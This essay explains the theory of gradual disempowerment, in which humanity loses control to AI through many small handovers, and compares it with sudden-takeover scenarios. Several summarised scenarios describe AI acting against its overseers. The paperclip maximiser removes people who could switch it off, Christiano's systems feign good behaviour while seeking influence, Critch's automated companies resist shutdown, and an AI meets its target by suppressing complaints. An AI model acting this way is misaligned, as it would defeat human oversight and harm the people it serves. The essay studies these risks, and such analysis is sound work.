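# Gradual disempowerment: losing control to AI without a decisive moment

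## What gradual disempowerment means

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people step by step, with no coordinated seizure of power. Some AI researchers think it could end as badly for humanity as a violent AI takeover. Others doubt it would be a catastrophe.

A town council could gradually lose control to AI without anyone proposing to hand it over. In the first year, its clerks use an AI system to draft letters and tidy up the minutes. A few years later the system drafts by-laws too, and the drafts are better than the old ones, so the council doesn't replace two clerks who retire. By year ten the councillors ask it which roads to repair first and what planning law permits, because it can draw on all of planning law and they can't. By year fifteen they have overruled its budget twice, and both times the money ran out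 by autumn. In year twenty the councillors still meet, debate and vote, but they approve whatever the system recommends because nobody at the council could put together an alternative. Each step saved money or improved a service, and most residents would have agreed to it.

The council is fictional, but the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* describes the same thing on the scale of a country. Politicians still formally make the decisions, but they turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, then for the wording, and eventually to find out what the law is. The paper argues that AI could end human control over the future without a sudden jump in ability or a plan to seize power. Steady improvement would be enough, because companies, governments and individuals all have reasons to replace people with AI that does the job better or more cheaply, and institutions that no longer need people will tend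 to stop serving them. If the loss of control became permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud released the paper in January 2025. A version followed that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper is an argument and reports no experiments.

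### The basic terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A world in which everyone lived comfortably might qualify if people had permanently lost any say in their future, while a plague that killed a third of a continent would not if the survivors' descendants recovered. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) takes her definition from the philosopher Toby Ord and notes that another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, words it more broadly, to cover all intelligent life that began on Earth. On Bostrom's wording, a future in which AI flourished and people did not might not count as an existential catastrophe.

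"Alignment" has two meanings here. An AI system is aligned when it does what the people it serves want. If someone asks for the cheapest direct flight, it books that flight. An institution is aligned when it produces broadly what people want. Kulveit and colleagues use coffee as their example. A customer in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because farmers, shippers and baristas, mostly out of self-interest, keep the supply going. They don't claim that the coffee trade is fair, and an institution can be aligned in this sense while treating many people badly. Aligned AI systems don't guarantee an aligned institution. Every program in a town hall could follow its instructions exactly while the council as a whole stopped producing what residents want.

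People keep institutions aligned partly through explicit influence, meaning deliberate acts such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or paying extra for fair-trade coffee. They also have implicit influence, because institutions can't run without their labour, taxes, obedience or attention. A government that needs soldiers can't treat soldiers' families too badly, even if nobody campaigns for them. A strike depends on both kinds of influence. The workers choose to walk out, which is explicit, but the walkout only hurts because the employer needs them. Once a machine can do the work, they can still walk out, but it won't matter much. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit influence does more to keep institutions in line than people realise, and that it is easy to underrate because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

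Relative disempowerment means that people stay well off, or get richer, while their share of influence over what happens shrinks. The founder of a small firm who sells shares as it grows may end up much richer but with far fewer votes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways livelier than ever, with modern tools for making art and keeping in touch across tribes, but remain marginal within the states around them. Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms. This happens on a small scale when richer newcomers price a family out of its home town. In the AI scenario, automated businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials everywhere, so people can't move somewhere cheaper.

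It is not settled how bad relative disempowerment would be on its own. Kulveit and colleagues say that in the economy it would be an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards held up, but that a similar outcome in culture is "not obviously bad in and of itself". The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, allows that some versions could look like a utopia, with people happy in a society that benevolent AI manages for them. It worries about a handover that people make unintentionally and that few would endorse. So part of the dispute over whether gradual disempowerment is an existential catastrophe is about whether a comfortable life without a say in how society is run counts as one, and evidence about AI can't settle that part.

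The point of no return is the time after which people could no longer regain control even if they all tried. For the council, it might be the year in which the last person who knows how to draw up a budget retires. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". In his scenario, people have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce is strong enough to stop anyone who tries to undo the arrangement. People may not notice the point of no return when it passes, and it may come well before anyone is worse off.

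### Sudden takeover and crunch time

Most writing about existential risk from AI has instead described a sudden takeover, in which AI systems seize control in a short, identifiable episode. Kasirzadeh sets out the standard reasoning, which owes a lot to Bostrom. A highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, including a trivial one. Whatever its goal, staying switched on and gathering resources will help to achieve it. So a superintelligent system given the job of making paperclips might get rid of the humans who could switch it off, then use everything within reach as material, including human bodies. It could do this without malice, as long as its goal left people out and it had enough power to pursue that goal.

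A more recent version is in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra summarises it in an 80,000 Hours podcast, developers rather suddenly hit on a system so clever that people are like mice or ants beside it, and it quickly transforms the physical world, for instance by inventing self-copying nanotechnology. Ord makes such a turning point part of the concept of existential catastrophe, writing that a true one must be "the decisive moment of human history".

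Kulveit and colleagues assume almost none of this. The AI systems in their account don't need to have hidden goals or outwit anyone, and may do exactly what their owners ask. The 80,000 Hours profile assumes that efforts to stop AI from scheming against people have succeeded, and examines what could still go wrong. Neither account rules out a sudden takeover, but the dispute is over whether preventing one would be enough.

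Gradual disempowerment also gives some reason to doubt that most of the risk from AI, and most of the chance to reduce it, will fall in "crunch time", the period around the arrival of human-level AI, as many people expect. A 2023 post, *What's going on with ‘crunch time’?*, suggests weighting each decision that affects how transformative AI turns out by how much it matters and how easily someone could still influence it. If the weightiest decisions cluster in one period, that period is crunch time. It might last a day or five years, and it might involve one decision by one actor or many thousands of decisions by many thousands of people.

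Cotra gave a concrete version in an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. She thinks that once AI can do AI research by itself, people might have a year or less before a superintelligence too powerful to control appears, though she also mentions periods of two and six years. In that time, people would have to redirect huge amounts of AI labour from making AI smarter to safety research, defence against biological and cyber attacks, and repairing political institutions. Anyone who accepts this has good reason to save money, staff and political attention for that period.

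But decisions may instead gradually become less important as humanity is disempowered, a possibility the 2023 post includes. There would then be no peak to prepare for, and anyone who waited for one would spend the years when decisions mattered most preparing for it. In the town hall, the decision not to replace two retired clerks may have mattered more than anything the councillors voted on in year twenty.

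In gradual disempowerment, control passes to AI through many small steps, which could take a long or short time. Some people who reject the picture of a sudden takeover still accept the idea of crunch time. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) opens by calling the powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise a stereotype, and says failure will probably look different. In the discussion underneath, Christiano added that the slow part of his story could look pretty brief to an onlooker, and that a robot takeover might follow within something like a year.

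### Power grabs and job loss

Gradual disempowerment differs from a power grab, in which a small group of people uses AI to take control from everyone else. *Alignment is not all you need*, an essay on the problems that would remain even with safe AI systems, treats the two dangers separately. Its "power" category covers the chance that whoever gets advanced AI first gains permanent military, economic or political dominance, and its "economics" category covers the leverage people would lose once AI produces all the wealth. A power grab leaves some people in control, whereas gradual disempowerment may leave even the owners and ministers who gained most from AI at the start as powerless as everybody else.

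A power grab and gradual disempowerment could look much the same in their early years, which makes them hard to tell apart for people living through them. In 80,000 Hours' description, the companies and governments that adopt AI first gain power, which pushes their rivals to follow. Later, a corporate board tries to go against its AI's advice, and the share price collapses. A mayor who used the town's AI system to shut out the opposition would be carrying out a power grab, but in the town described above, even the mayor can't overrule the system.

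Gradual disempowerment is broader than ordinary job loss. Earlier machines took over particular tasks such as weaving, washing clothes or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. Losing his job to a loom could be disastrous for a weaver, but employers in general still needed workers, and the state still needed taxpayers and soldiers. Under gradual disempowerment, this general need for people would be disappearing. It can also advance faster than unemployment, as with the councillors in year twenty, who all still have their seats and salaries.

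Many people seem to think about AI only in terms of ordinary job loss. Cotra recalls a 2024 panel in New York where the moderator asked whether AI would, more likely than not, be able to do everything humans can do by 2030. About seven of the ten panellists raised their hands. Later the moderator asked whether AI would create or destroy more jobs over the following ten years, and eight of the ten expected it to create more. When she pressed some of them on the tension between these answers, they fell back on a much milder idea of such an AI.

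### Where the idea comes from

The idea is much older than the name, though the writers who developed it do not all foresee the same ending. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* in June 1863, the writer Samuel Butler, signing himself "Cellarius", warned that machines were gaining ground "day by day" and that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, though probably better off than before. He called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, it proved that the servitude had already begun. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a reason for Butler's warning: machines can act faster than people can understand their actions, so criticism may come long after it could have helped. His example was a factory owner whose automated plant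 bankrupts him with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Christiano's 2019 post extended the worry from single machines to whole societies, in which AI gets ever better at hitting measurable targets such as higher profit or less reported crime, while human reasoning loses influence over where society is heading. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) described a "production web" of competing automated companies that trade among themselves until people can neither follow nor stop them, with no single culprit. Kasirzadeh in 2024 contrasted "decisive" AI risk with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms build up until a shock causes a collapse. Kulveit and colleagues then combined the economy, culture and the state in one argument centred on the loss of implicit influence.

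Butler's jibe about servitude still has some force, because people living through a slow change have little to compare it with. A councillor who joins in year fifteen compares the town hall with how it was in year fourteen and sees nothing odd. This is called a shifting baseline. People judge the present against a recent state that had already changed, so they miss the long-run change. Would anyone notice gradual disempowerment while people could still reverse it? And if people can lose control without a decisive moment, does it make sense to watch one period more closely than all others?

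## Whether a catastrophe can happen without a decisive moment

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential, which happens when only bad futures remain open to it. In those futures people may be extinct, alive without a civilisation, or living in a civilisation that still works but has "little or no value". This definition seems at first to leave room for a slow catastrophe, because it doesn't depend on how long the loss takes.

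But Ord also puts a condition on timing. In a passage Kasirzadeh quotes, he takes "catastrophe" in its usual sense of a single decisive event and excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum". Taken literally, this would mean that gradual disempowerment could never be an existential catastrophe, even if it left people powerless forever, because it consists of many events, most of them minor, such as not replacing a clerk who retires.

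Kasirzadeh objects that this leaves out accumulative risk, in which smaller harms build up. She compares it to climate change, where no single emission does much damage, and to the build-up of nuclear weapons, where each addition makes the world slightly more dangerous.

Ord's treatment of climate change is closer to hers than his condition suggests. A 2020 post for the research group Convergence Analysis collects his remarks on slow disasters. Ord thinks that if people's actions this century all but guarantee a disaster in a later one, the catastrophe could still count as happening this century. When he estimates the risks of the next hundred years, he includes any disaster whose point of no return falls within them, even if the damage comes afterwards. He also accepts catastrophes in which nothing gets worse. Permanently giving up technological progress might be one, just as parents can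 ruin a child's prospects by never educating them, without causing any immediate suffering. So the people alive at Ord's decisive moment may never feel its effects.

It is also possible to define an existential catastrophe without mentioning a moment. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers several definitions, one of which compares the expected value of humanity's future at two dates. Expected value is an average over all the ways the future could go, with likelier futures counting for more. On this definition, an existential catastrophe occurs between the two dates if

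V₁ − V₂ > α(V₁ − X)

where V₁ and V₂ are the expected values at the earlier and later dates, X is the value if humanity went painlessly extinct at once, and α is a large fraction, such as 50% or 90%. Suppose X is zero and the expected value falls by 2% a year. No single year comes anywhere near a 50% loss, but every stretch of 35 years exceeds it. The catastrophe then belongs to the whole stretch. The definition relies on objective chances, like a fair coin's even chance of landing heads whatever anyone believes, and Greaves admits that it is hard to say which science would supply such chances for a whole society.

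### Three meanings of "no decisive moment"

The claim that humanity could lose control without a decisive moment may mean one of three things: that no single event would cause the loss, that people would never recognise any moment as the one when they lost control, or that there would be no point of no return. Even if the first two are true, there could still be a point after which people can't turn back.

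A woman is asleep in a rowing boat drifting towards a waterfall. No single gust or eddy carries the boat over the edge, and no sign on the bank warns her. But there is still a last point from which she could have reached the bank if she had woken up.

The same reasoning applies to any permanent loss of control. If people can reverse course today, and from some later date can never do so again, there must be a last time when they could. Otherwise, either they always keep that ability, in which case the loss isn't permanent and isn't an existential catastrophe, or they never had it.

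It may be impossible to date the last time people could have regained control. If their chance of doing so slid from 90% to 1% over forty years, choosing the year it fell below 5% as the cutoff would be a matter of convention. But people would clearly have been able to turn back at the start and almost certainly unable to at the end. So Ord is right that an existential catastrophe has a decisive moment if he means a boundary in time, even a blurred one, though as Kasirzadeh rightly says, it doesn't have to be a single event.

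### What four accounts say about the turning point

In part I of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes people correcting AI systems that hit a target while missing its purpose, such as a law enforcement system that reduces complaints by suppressing them. The corrections work until the world becomes too complicated for people to work out what to correct next. They hand that job to AI too, and it also ends up pursuing something easy to measure. Christiano thinks a consensus may never form that things have gone wrong. People really are getting richer for a while, the changes look a lot like ordinary corporate lobbying, and any country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. People eventually lose any real ability to steer society, passing a point of no return that no particular event marks.

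Part II ends in a visible breakdown. Some AI systems have come to seek influence for themselves, and they behave well only while that is the best way to get it. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes a few automated systems malfunction, and their failures cause others to fail. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure. He expects it during a crisis because that is when recovery would first be impossible, so the point of no return and the visible disaster happen close together. Of all these stories, part II is closest to Ord's single decisive event, though the disaster is only possible because of years of growing reliance on automation.

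Christiano also describes a version of part II without any destruction. Military leaders give an order and find that nobody carries it out. They panic and try to respond, but the response has to go through the same automated institutions and also fails. In the 2021 interview with Filan, the host of AXRP, Christiano compared humanity to a very rich person whose instructions to subordinates somehow have no effect, and who can't tell who is responsible. He thought this kind of drift was more likely than open conflict because he didn't expect people to resist very hard. If they did, he said, violence could break out. So whether there is a visible moment may depend less on the AI systems than on how hard people resist.

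Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells several versions of a story about the production web, a network of automated companies that trade among themselves, with the steps in a different order each time. The versions differ in whether AI replaces managers or engineers first, and in whether the banks automate too or can't keep up. They all end the same way because competition rewards whichever company automates faster. Critch compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Removing any one company or decision from the story would not prevent the disaster, since another would have much the same effect.

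For years in Critch's story, even the companies' own board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time humanity realises "with collective certainty" that the companies' aims conflict with its survival, the companies are well defended and supply people's basic needs, so nobody can stop them. In one version, some people ask their governments to shut the production web down earlier, while the companies' aims are still in doubt, but the governments find that they would have to fight a civil war to do it. People die out later, as farmland, drinking water and oxygen run short. The point of no return, the moment of recognition and the final disaster may be years apart.

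In Kasirzadeh's account, a dramatic event triggers the collapse but isn't its main cause. She imagines a world in 2040 where automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos and misinformation have made rational public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, and mass surveillance is nearly everywhere. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, people who no longer trust their institutions riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A healthier society might have survived the same attack, so the attack explains the timing of the collapse better than its cause. The attack was the point of no return if people could still have repaired the existing damage the day before it. But if they couldn't, and some such shock was bound to come eventually,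 that point had already passed.

Her account is weakest on why society wouldn't recover. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is so interconnected that a collapse in one region can quickly spread everywhere, as the disruption from COVID-19 did. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it does little to show that the collapse would last. Most economies, for example, were growing again within a couple of years of the pandemic's start.

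In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people can become permanently powerless without a triggering event such as a blackout, a war or an ignored order. This fits the phrase "without a decisive moment" better than the other accounts do, but Kulveit and colleagues also have more to prove. Kasirzadeh can use the collapse to explain how people finally lose control, whereas they have to show that ordinary economic and political pressures are strong enough to cause that final loss.

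### A point of no return in an ordinary year

A toy example with made-up numbers shows how a point of no return can pass without anything unusual happening. Suppose people have 100 units of "leverage", meaning everything they could use to change course if they all acted together, including votes, strikes, money and skills. Their leverage falls by 3% a year as AI takes over more work. Reversing course would take 20 units at the start, and that requirement rises by 4% a year because there are more AI systems to replace and fewer people who remember how to manage without them.

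After t years, people have 100 × 0.97ᵗ units of leverage and need 20 × 1.04ᵗ. The two are equal when (1.04 ÷ 0.97)ᵗ = 5, which happens after about 23 years.

| Year | Leverage people have | Leverage they need to reverse course |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 10 | 73.7 | 29.6 |
| 20 | 54.4 | 43.8 |
| 23 | 49.6 | 49.3 |
| 24 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| 40 | 29.6 | 96.0 |

People can barely reverse course in year 23, and by year 24 they no longer can, although they still have nearly half the leverage they started with. They lose about 1.5 units of leverage between those two years, half as much as in the first year, so anyone who watched only their leverage would think the decline was slowing. If a takeover becomes visible when leverage falls to 10 units, nobody sees one until year 76, more than 50 years after people lost the ability to reverse course.

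People choosing careers to reduce the risk from AI often plan around when AI might take over. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that they should plan around when it will be too late to change the outcome, which could be years earlier. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe and other developers are about to build and release their own. In another, AI persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that governments can't take the risk seriously. The example closest to gradual disempowerment involves only weak, narrow AI systems, which have spread through the economy and are so profitable that political opposition blocks efforts to slow AI development or keep AI out of positions of power. By then it may be too late to change the outcome, even though no AI system is in charge of much.

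Kokotajlo's point of no return is the day when "we AI risk reducers" can no longer do much about the risk. That day can come well before humanity as a whole runs out of options. In the toy example, suppose the people who want to reverse course hold only half of the leverage. They start with 50 units instead of 100, and the requirement exceeds their leverage after about 13 years. For the next ten years, humanity could still turn back if everyone agreed to, but the half that wants to can't do it alone. A point of no return therefore depends on what AI can do, who is trying to turn back, and how many others will join them.

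The crossing would also be hard to predict, because people can't easily measure how much leverage they would need to reverse course without trying to do so. The lines would cross after about 27 years if the true requirement at the start were 15 units, and after about 20 if it were 25. Kokotajlo allows that people may lose influence over several years rather than on one day, and that the process may already have begun.

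### Whether anyone could show that the loss was permanent

Permanent loss of control is harder to establish than the toy example suggests, because year 23 is a point of no return only if both trends continue forever. Suppose that in year 30 someone invents a way to run essential services without AI, which halves the leverage people need to reverse course. They would then need about 32 units and have about 40, so they could reverse course, though they would have only three years to do so if the old trends resumed. A claim in year 25 that humanity had lost control for good would have been wrong, even though every figure available at the time supported it.

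Greaves describes a similar problem with a sudden takeover. Suppose a totalitarian regime uses AI to seize the whole world, and its rule looks permanent. If an existential catastrophe is an event that actually destroys most of the future's value, nobody living under the regime can be sure that one has happened, because the regime might still fall. Conversely, in a thought experiment that Greaves calls *Secret lock-in*, AI has made a dictatorship impossible to overthrow, but only its inner circle knows this, so everyone else still reasonably hopes that the resistance will win. Greaves thinks the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over, and that learning the truth later would only be evidence of it.

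We can't expect certainty that people have lost control permanently, whether the takeover is sudden or gradual. But the claim still needs reasons, and dependence on AI isn't enough, because people delegate decisions all the time while keeping the ability to change the rules or replace whoever makes the decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines each step by which AI could lead to extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and every realistic means of regaining it. Failure to regain control by a particular date doesn't prove permanence, so the paper also asks for an explanation of why people would remain unable to regain it.

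They also describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can do to control them, and note that a widening gap doesn't have to end in disaster, because the existing safeguards may still be enough. In the toy example, suppose people's leverage stops falling at 60 and the leverage they need stops rising at 50. People then become more dependent on AI but always have enough leverage to turn back. The figures for the first 16 years are the same as in the original example, so people couldn't tell from those years of falling leverage which of the two cases they were in.

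Lost skills alone would rarely make disempowerment permanent. A council that has forgotten how to draw up a budget can hire a treasurer from the next town. If no town has one left, people can learn again from old budgets and textbooks, though slowly and with plenty of mistakes. For the loss to be permanent, something has to stop people from relearning or punish them when they try. Christiano's *What failure looks like* suggests one such obstacle, which is that countries that slow down fall behind their rivals. In Critch's story, the companies can defend themselves and many people can't live without what they produce. Whether gradual disempowerment could be permanent depends much more on whether obstacles like these would last than on how much work people hand over.

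Someone who finds all this too uncertain might prefer to leave gradual disempowerment out of an estimate of existential risk. Sienicki and Sienicki explain why that would be a mistake. They split the total risk into two parts:

total risk = P(disaster) × P(permanent loss, given a disaster) + P(permanent loss without a disaster)

The total chance of permanent loss is the chance that it follows a disaster, meaning an AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, plus the chance that it happens without one. Gradual disempowerment can fall under the second part. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a disaster is 10%, the chance that a disaster leads to permanent loss is 20%, and the chance that permanent loss happens without a disaster is 3%. The total is then 5%. Leaving out the second part would give 2%, which assumes that permanent loss without a disaster is impossible.

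## How handing work to AI could weaken human influence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they need people, and that AI could remove that need. Their argument has five premises (claims 1 to 5) and a conclusion (claim 6).

| Claim | Is it empirical? |
|---|---|
| 1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will. | Partly. Researchers could measure what people want and what they get, but someone has to decide how close a match is good enough. |
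| 2. People keep these systems aligned through explicit influence, such as voting, and through implicit influence, because the systems run on human work and thought. | Yes. It is a claim about causes, and history can support or undermine it. |
| 3. If the systems rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results might drift away from what people want. | Yes, but it predicts what would happen in conditions nobody has lived in. |
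| 4. Where the systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. | Yes. |
| 5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make it worse in the others. | Yes. |
| 6. If the systems become misaligned enough, people would probably lose the power to command resources or influence events, and might be unable even to feed themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe. | The first sentence is a prediction. The second is a judgement about what matters. |

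Claims 3 and 4 only concern what might happen, so the five claims together show that gradual disempowerment is possible, not that it is likely. The argument also assumes that AI will be able to do nearly all human work better or more cheaply than people can.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks the list needs a seventh claim, that AI systems will increasingly act without anyone directing them. He argues that people who insist on directing their AI will lose to people who don't, because directing it takes time. He adds this claim because the economist Tyler Cowen's response to the paper seemed to assume that every AI system would have an owner who controlled it.

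The essay *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* disputes claim 1. Kulveit and colleagues call today's systems "fairly aligned" without explaining how they measured this. The essay cites the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined 1,779 policy issues in the United States between 1981 and 2002 and found that when most citizens disagree with economic elites or organised interests, they generally lose. If so, people have less influence to lose than claim 1 suggests and are in a worse position to defend it.

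But the same finding fits claim 2 rather well. American governments build roads and schools even though voters' wishes seem to have little effect on policy. A plausible reason is that these governments need workers and taxpayers.

### Whether being needed protects people

In his 1863 letter, Butler supposed that machines would treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examined this idea with a mathematical model of natural selection. Selection can act on AI systems even if they don't want to reproduce, because developers copy some systems more than others, and the ones they copy most become common.

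In the model, an AI system can either spend some of its resources helping people or spend all of them on copying itself. Helping people makes them richer and more numerous, which benefits every AI system, including those that didn't help. Similarly, if one shop pays for a clinic, the shop next door also gets healthier customers. A family of systems that helps people therefore has fewer resources left for copying itself than its competitors do. This disadvantage remains even when the systems depend on people.

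Helpfulness can survive if people reward the particular AI systems that help them. Lo and Zhao focus on repairs as the reward. Copies of an AI system share a design and often the same computers, so one fault can disable them all. If people then restore the helpful copies first, those copies are more likely to survive the failure.

Some invented numbers show how the insurance works. In a normal year, each self-interested copy becomes three copies and each helpful one becomes two. One year in five, a shared fault strikes, and people restore all the helpful copies but only a tenth of the others. If f is the helpful share of the family, its long-run growth rate is

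g(f) = 0.8 × ln(3 − f) + 0.2 × ln(0.1 + 0.9f)

The formula uses logarithms because growth compounds, so one terrible year can undo several good ones. Growth is fastest when about half the copies are helpful. If the systems learn to repair themselves, so that 60% of the self-interested copies survive a fault without help, the last term becomes 0.2 × ln(0.6 + 0.4f), and the family grows fastest with no helpful copies.

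| Helpful share | Average yearly growth when AI relies on people for repairs | Average yearly growth when AI can mostly repair itself |
|---|---|---|
| None | × 1.52 | × 2.17 |
| Half | × 1.85 | × 1.99 |
| All | × 1.74 | × 1.74 |

Lo and Zhao find two such thresholds when repairs are the only help people give. If people are too bad at telling which systems are helpful, selection favours systems that give no help, even among those that can't repair themselves. The same happens if the systems are good enough at repairing themselves, even when people identify the helpful ones perfectly. Helpfulness can also persist at a level too low for people to survive. In the model, however, AI that can't repair itself never drives the human population to zero, because the AI declines when the human population does.

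This makes claim 2 more precise. A government or company that needs people in general may still treat them badly unless they can withdraw their help from it in particular. Workers can do this by striking, but taxpayers mostly can't, since few people can choose which government to pay.

### Wages, spending and production

Most households live mainly on wages, and firms make what those households will pay for. A baker opens at seven because people on their way to work buy bread then. The baker will serve them without caring about them, as long as they have money.

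If AI takes over the work, more of the money goes to the owners of AI systems, to the state in taxes, and back into automated firms, which buy chips, electricity and land. Suppose households spend £70 of every £100 spent today. If the economy then grows tenfold, so that each £100 of spending becomes £1,000, and households spend £300 of that, they can buy more than four times as much as before. But their share of the spending that steers production has dropped from 70% to 30%. This is relative disempowerment, and households would experience it as getting richer. The most common reply to this part of the argument is that households that owned the AI systems would also receive some of the remaining money.

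In an August 2025 interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, described how relative disempowerment might become absolute. He expects a long comfortable period in which services get cheaper and better and nobody has much reason to take anything from people. The danger comes after the machine economy has doubled so many times that something basic, perhaps land or energy, runs short and people have to bid against automated businesses for it.

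It isn't obvious that people would lose out. In the online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, one critic estimated that feeding everyone costs about 1% of world output, and that this share would fall as output grew. Another participant replied that food is a low standard, and that keeping people as comfortable as they are now would take something like all of today's output. But that would be only 10% of the output of an economy ten times the size, so such an economy could afford it. It is less clear whether whoever controlled the economy would choose to spend that much on people. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" in which people fail to keep even a small share forever.

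### Why employers would hand over the work

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures to replace people with AI, the most familiar of which is competition. If one firm's AI approves a purchase in seconds while its rival waits for a meeting, the faster firm gets the better price and then attracts the investors. A defender of the argument wrote in the online discussion that holding a real meeting will be "organizational suicide" once AI can simulate a human one in seconds.

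Firms can also delegate a lot of work to AI while keeping their staff. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. Such a team may win because it is faster, even if its work reflects human values less well than the work of people without AI. A newspaper could keep all its reporters while its articles gradually became less like anything they would have chosen to write.

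AI labour is also cheap to copy. A hospital that wants a hundred more nurses has to wait years for them to train, but a developer who has trained one AI system can run thousands of copies for the cost of computers and electricity. Lo and Zhao note that OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 AI agents at once in September 2026 on one mathematical problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. But copies of the same system can all make the same mistake at once, which gives a careful hospital a reason to keep some human nurses.

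Employers also face lighter rules when they use AI than when they hire people. They have to give staff a minimum wage, rest breaks, sick pay and notice, and pay payroll taxes, but none of this applies to software. Taxing AI revenue instead of wages is one way a parliament could fairly quickly reduce the pressure to replace workers. Mowshowitz favours trying this, but he wonders how tax officials would tell AI revenue from wages once most people do their jobs under an AI's direction.

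The remaining pressure to hand work to AI comes from expectations about what it will soon be able to do. A seventeen-year-old who thinks AI will do all translation by the time she graduates will study something else, and a translation agency that thinks so will stop taking trainees. Both may do this years before AI can do the job well. If enough people make the same choice, clients will turn to AI because there are too few translators. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes the result as a kind of debt. The savings are immediate, but the loss of people who could maintain or correct the system stays hidden until something breaks.

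*The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses a small mathematical model to track how people's skill and their delegation to AI change. In the model, people learn by doing tasks and forget as they delegate them. A fully skilled population that tries a little delegation goes back to doing the work itself if AI is less capable than a fully skilled person, but even a little delegation keeps growing once AI is more capable.

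In the same model, a population that has lost all its skill can never relearn it, even if someone takes the AI away. This follows from the assumption that people learn in proportion to the skill they still have, which rules out learning from textbooks alone. If any skill remains, it grows back once the AI is gone, so a few working translators could be enough to train the next generation.

### The state when it needs fewer citizens

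Governments need their citizens' money, and they need some citizens to serve as police, soldiers and officials. Duvenaud thinks these needs explain why Western states have treated people well for the last two or three hundred years, and he told Wiblin that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Countries that educated their people and gave them political rights had stronger armies and more productive economies.

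Taxes are the simplest case. A government that relies on income tax loses money when its people are too sick, badly educated or angry to work. If it relies on taxes from AI companies instead, as oil states rely on oil, it has to avoid upsetting those companies. Mowshowitz doubts that taxes matter so much. He points out that many Americans pay no federal income tax but can still vote. He thinks ordinary people's bargaining power comes more from their ability to rebel or stop working.

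Soldiers and police limit a ruler's power more than taxpayers do. A president who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, because their own families may be in it. Automated forces would remove that worry. Rulers also need many officials to carry out their policies, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that a bureaucracy made of people can only do what its staff can think of and are willing to do. A benefits officer who finds a rule cruel can overlook a missed deadline. An AI system that applied the same rule correctly in every case would do the job better, but claimants would lose that leniency.

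Elections would continue, but a vote changes something only if officials, judges and soldiers act on the result, which they do partly because each expects the others to. If AI systems did their jobs, an election's effect would depend on what those systems, or whoever instructs them, allow. So explicit influence partly depends on implicit influence, which is why claim 3 is that both would weaken.

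Duvenaud expects voters to notice that something is wrong. He told Wiblin that every party will promise to protect jobs, but none will have a workable way to slow automation without falling behind other countries. Disappointed voters will try another party and get the same result. He also expects governments to restrict protest. He thinks a country can tolerate some people blocking roads when most have to be at work, but not when 30% or 40% have nothing else to do. He agreed with Wiblin that, oddly, people would lose their political freedom because they had become such effective activists.

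Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, describes how elections could lose their force more slowly. AI systems that select news to attract attention make a small, dramatic crisis look more urgent than a large, dull one, and governments shift money and staff toward the small one. An economist hired to spot a crash ten years ahead is repeatedly reassigned to the latest emergency and eventually resigns. Once this has happened enough times, nobody left in government can question an AI system's advice, and rebuilding the team would cost more than any minister will spend. Citizens still vote and their representatives still approve budgets, but the real choices happen earlier, inside systems they can't follow.

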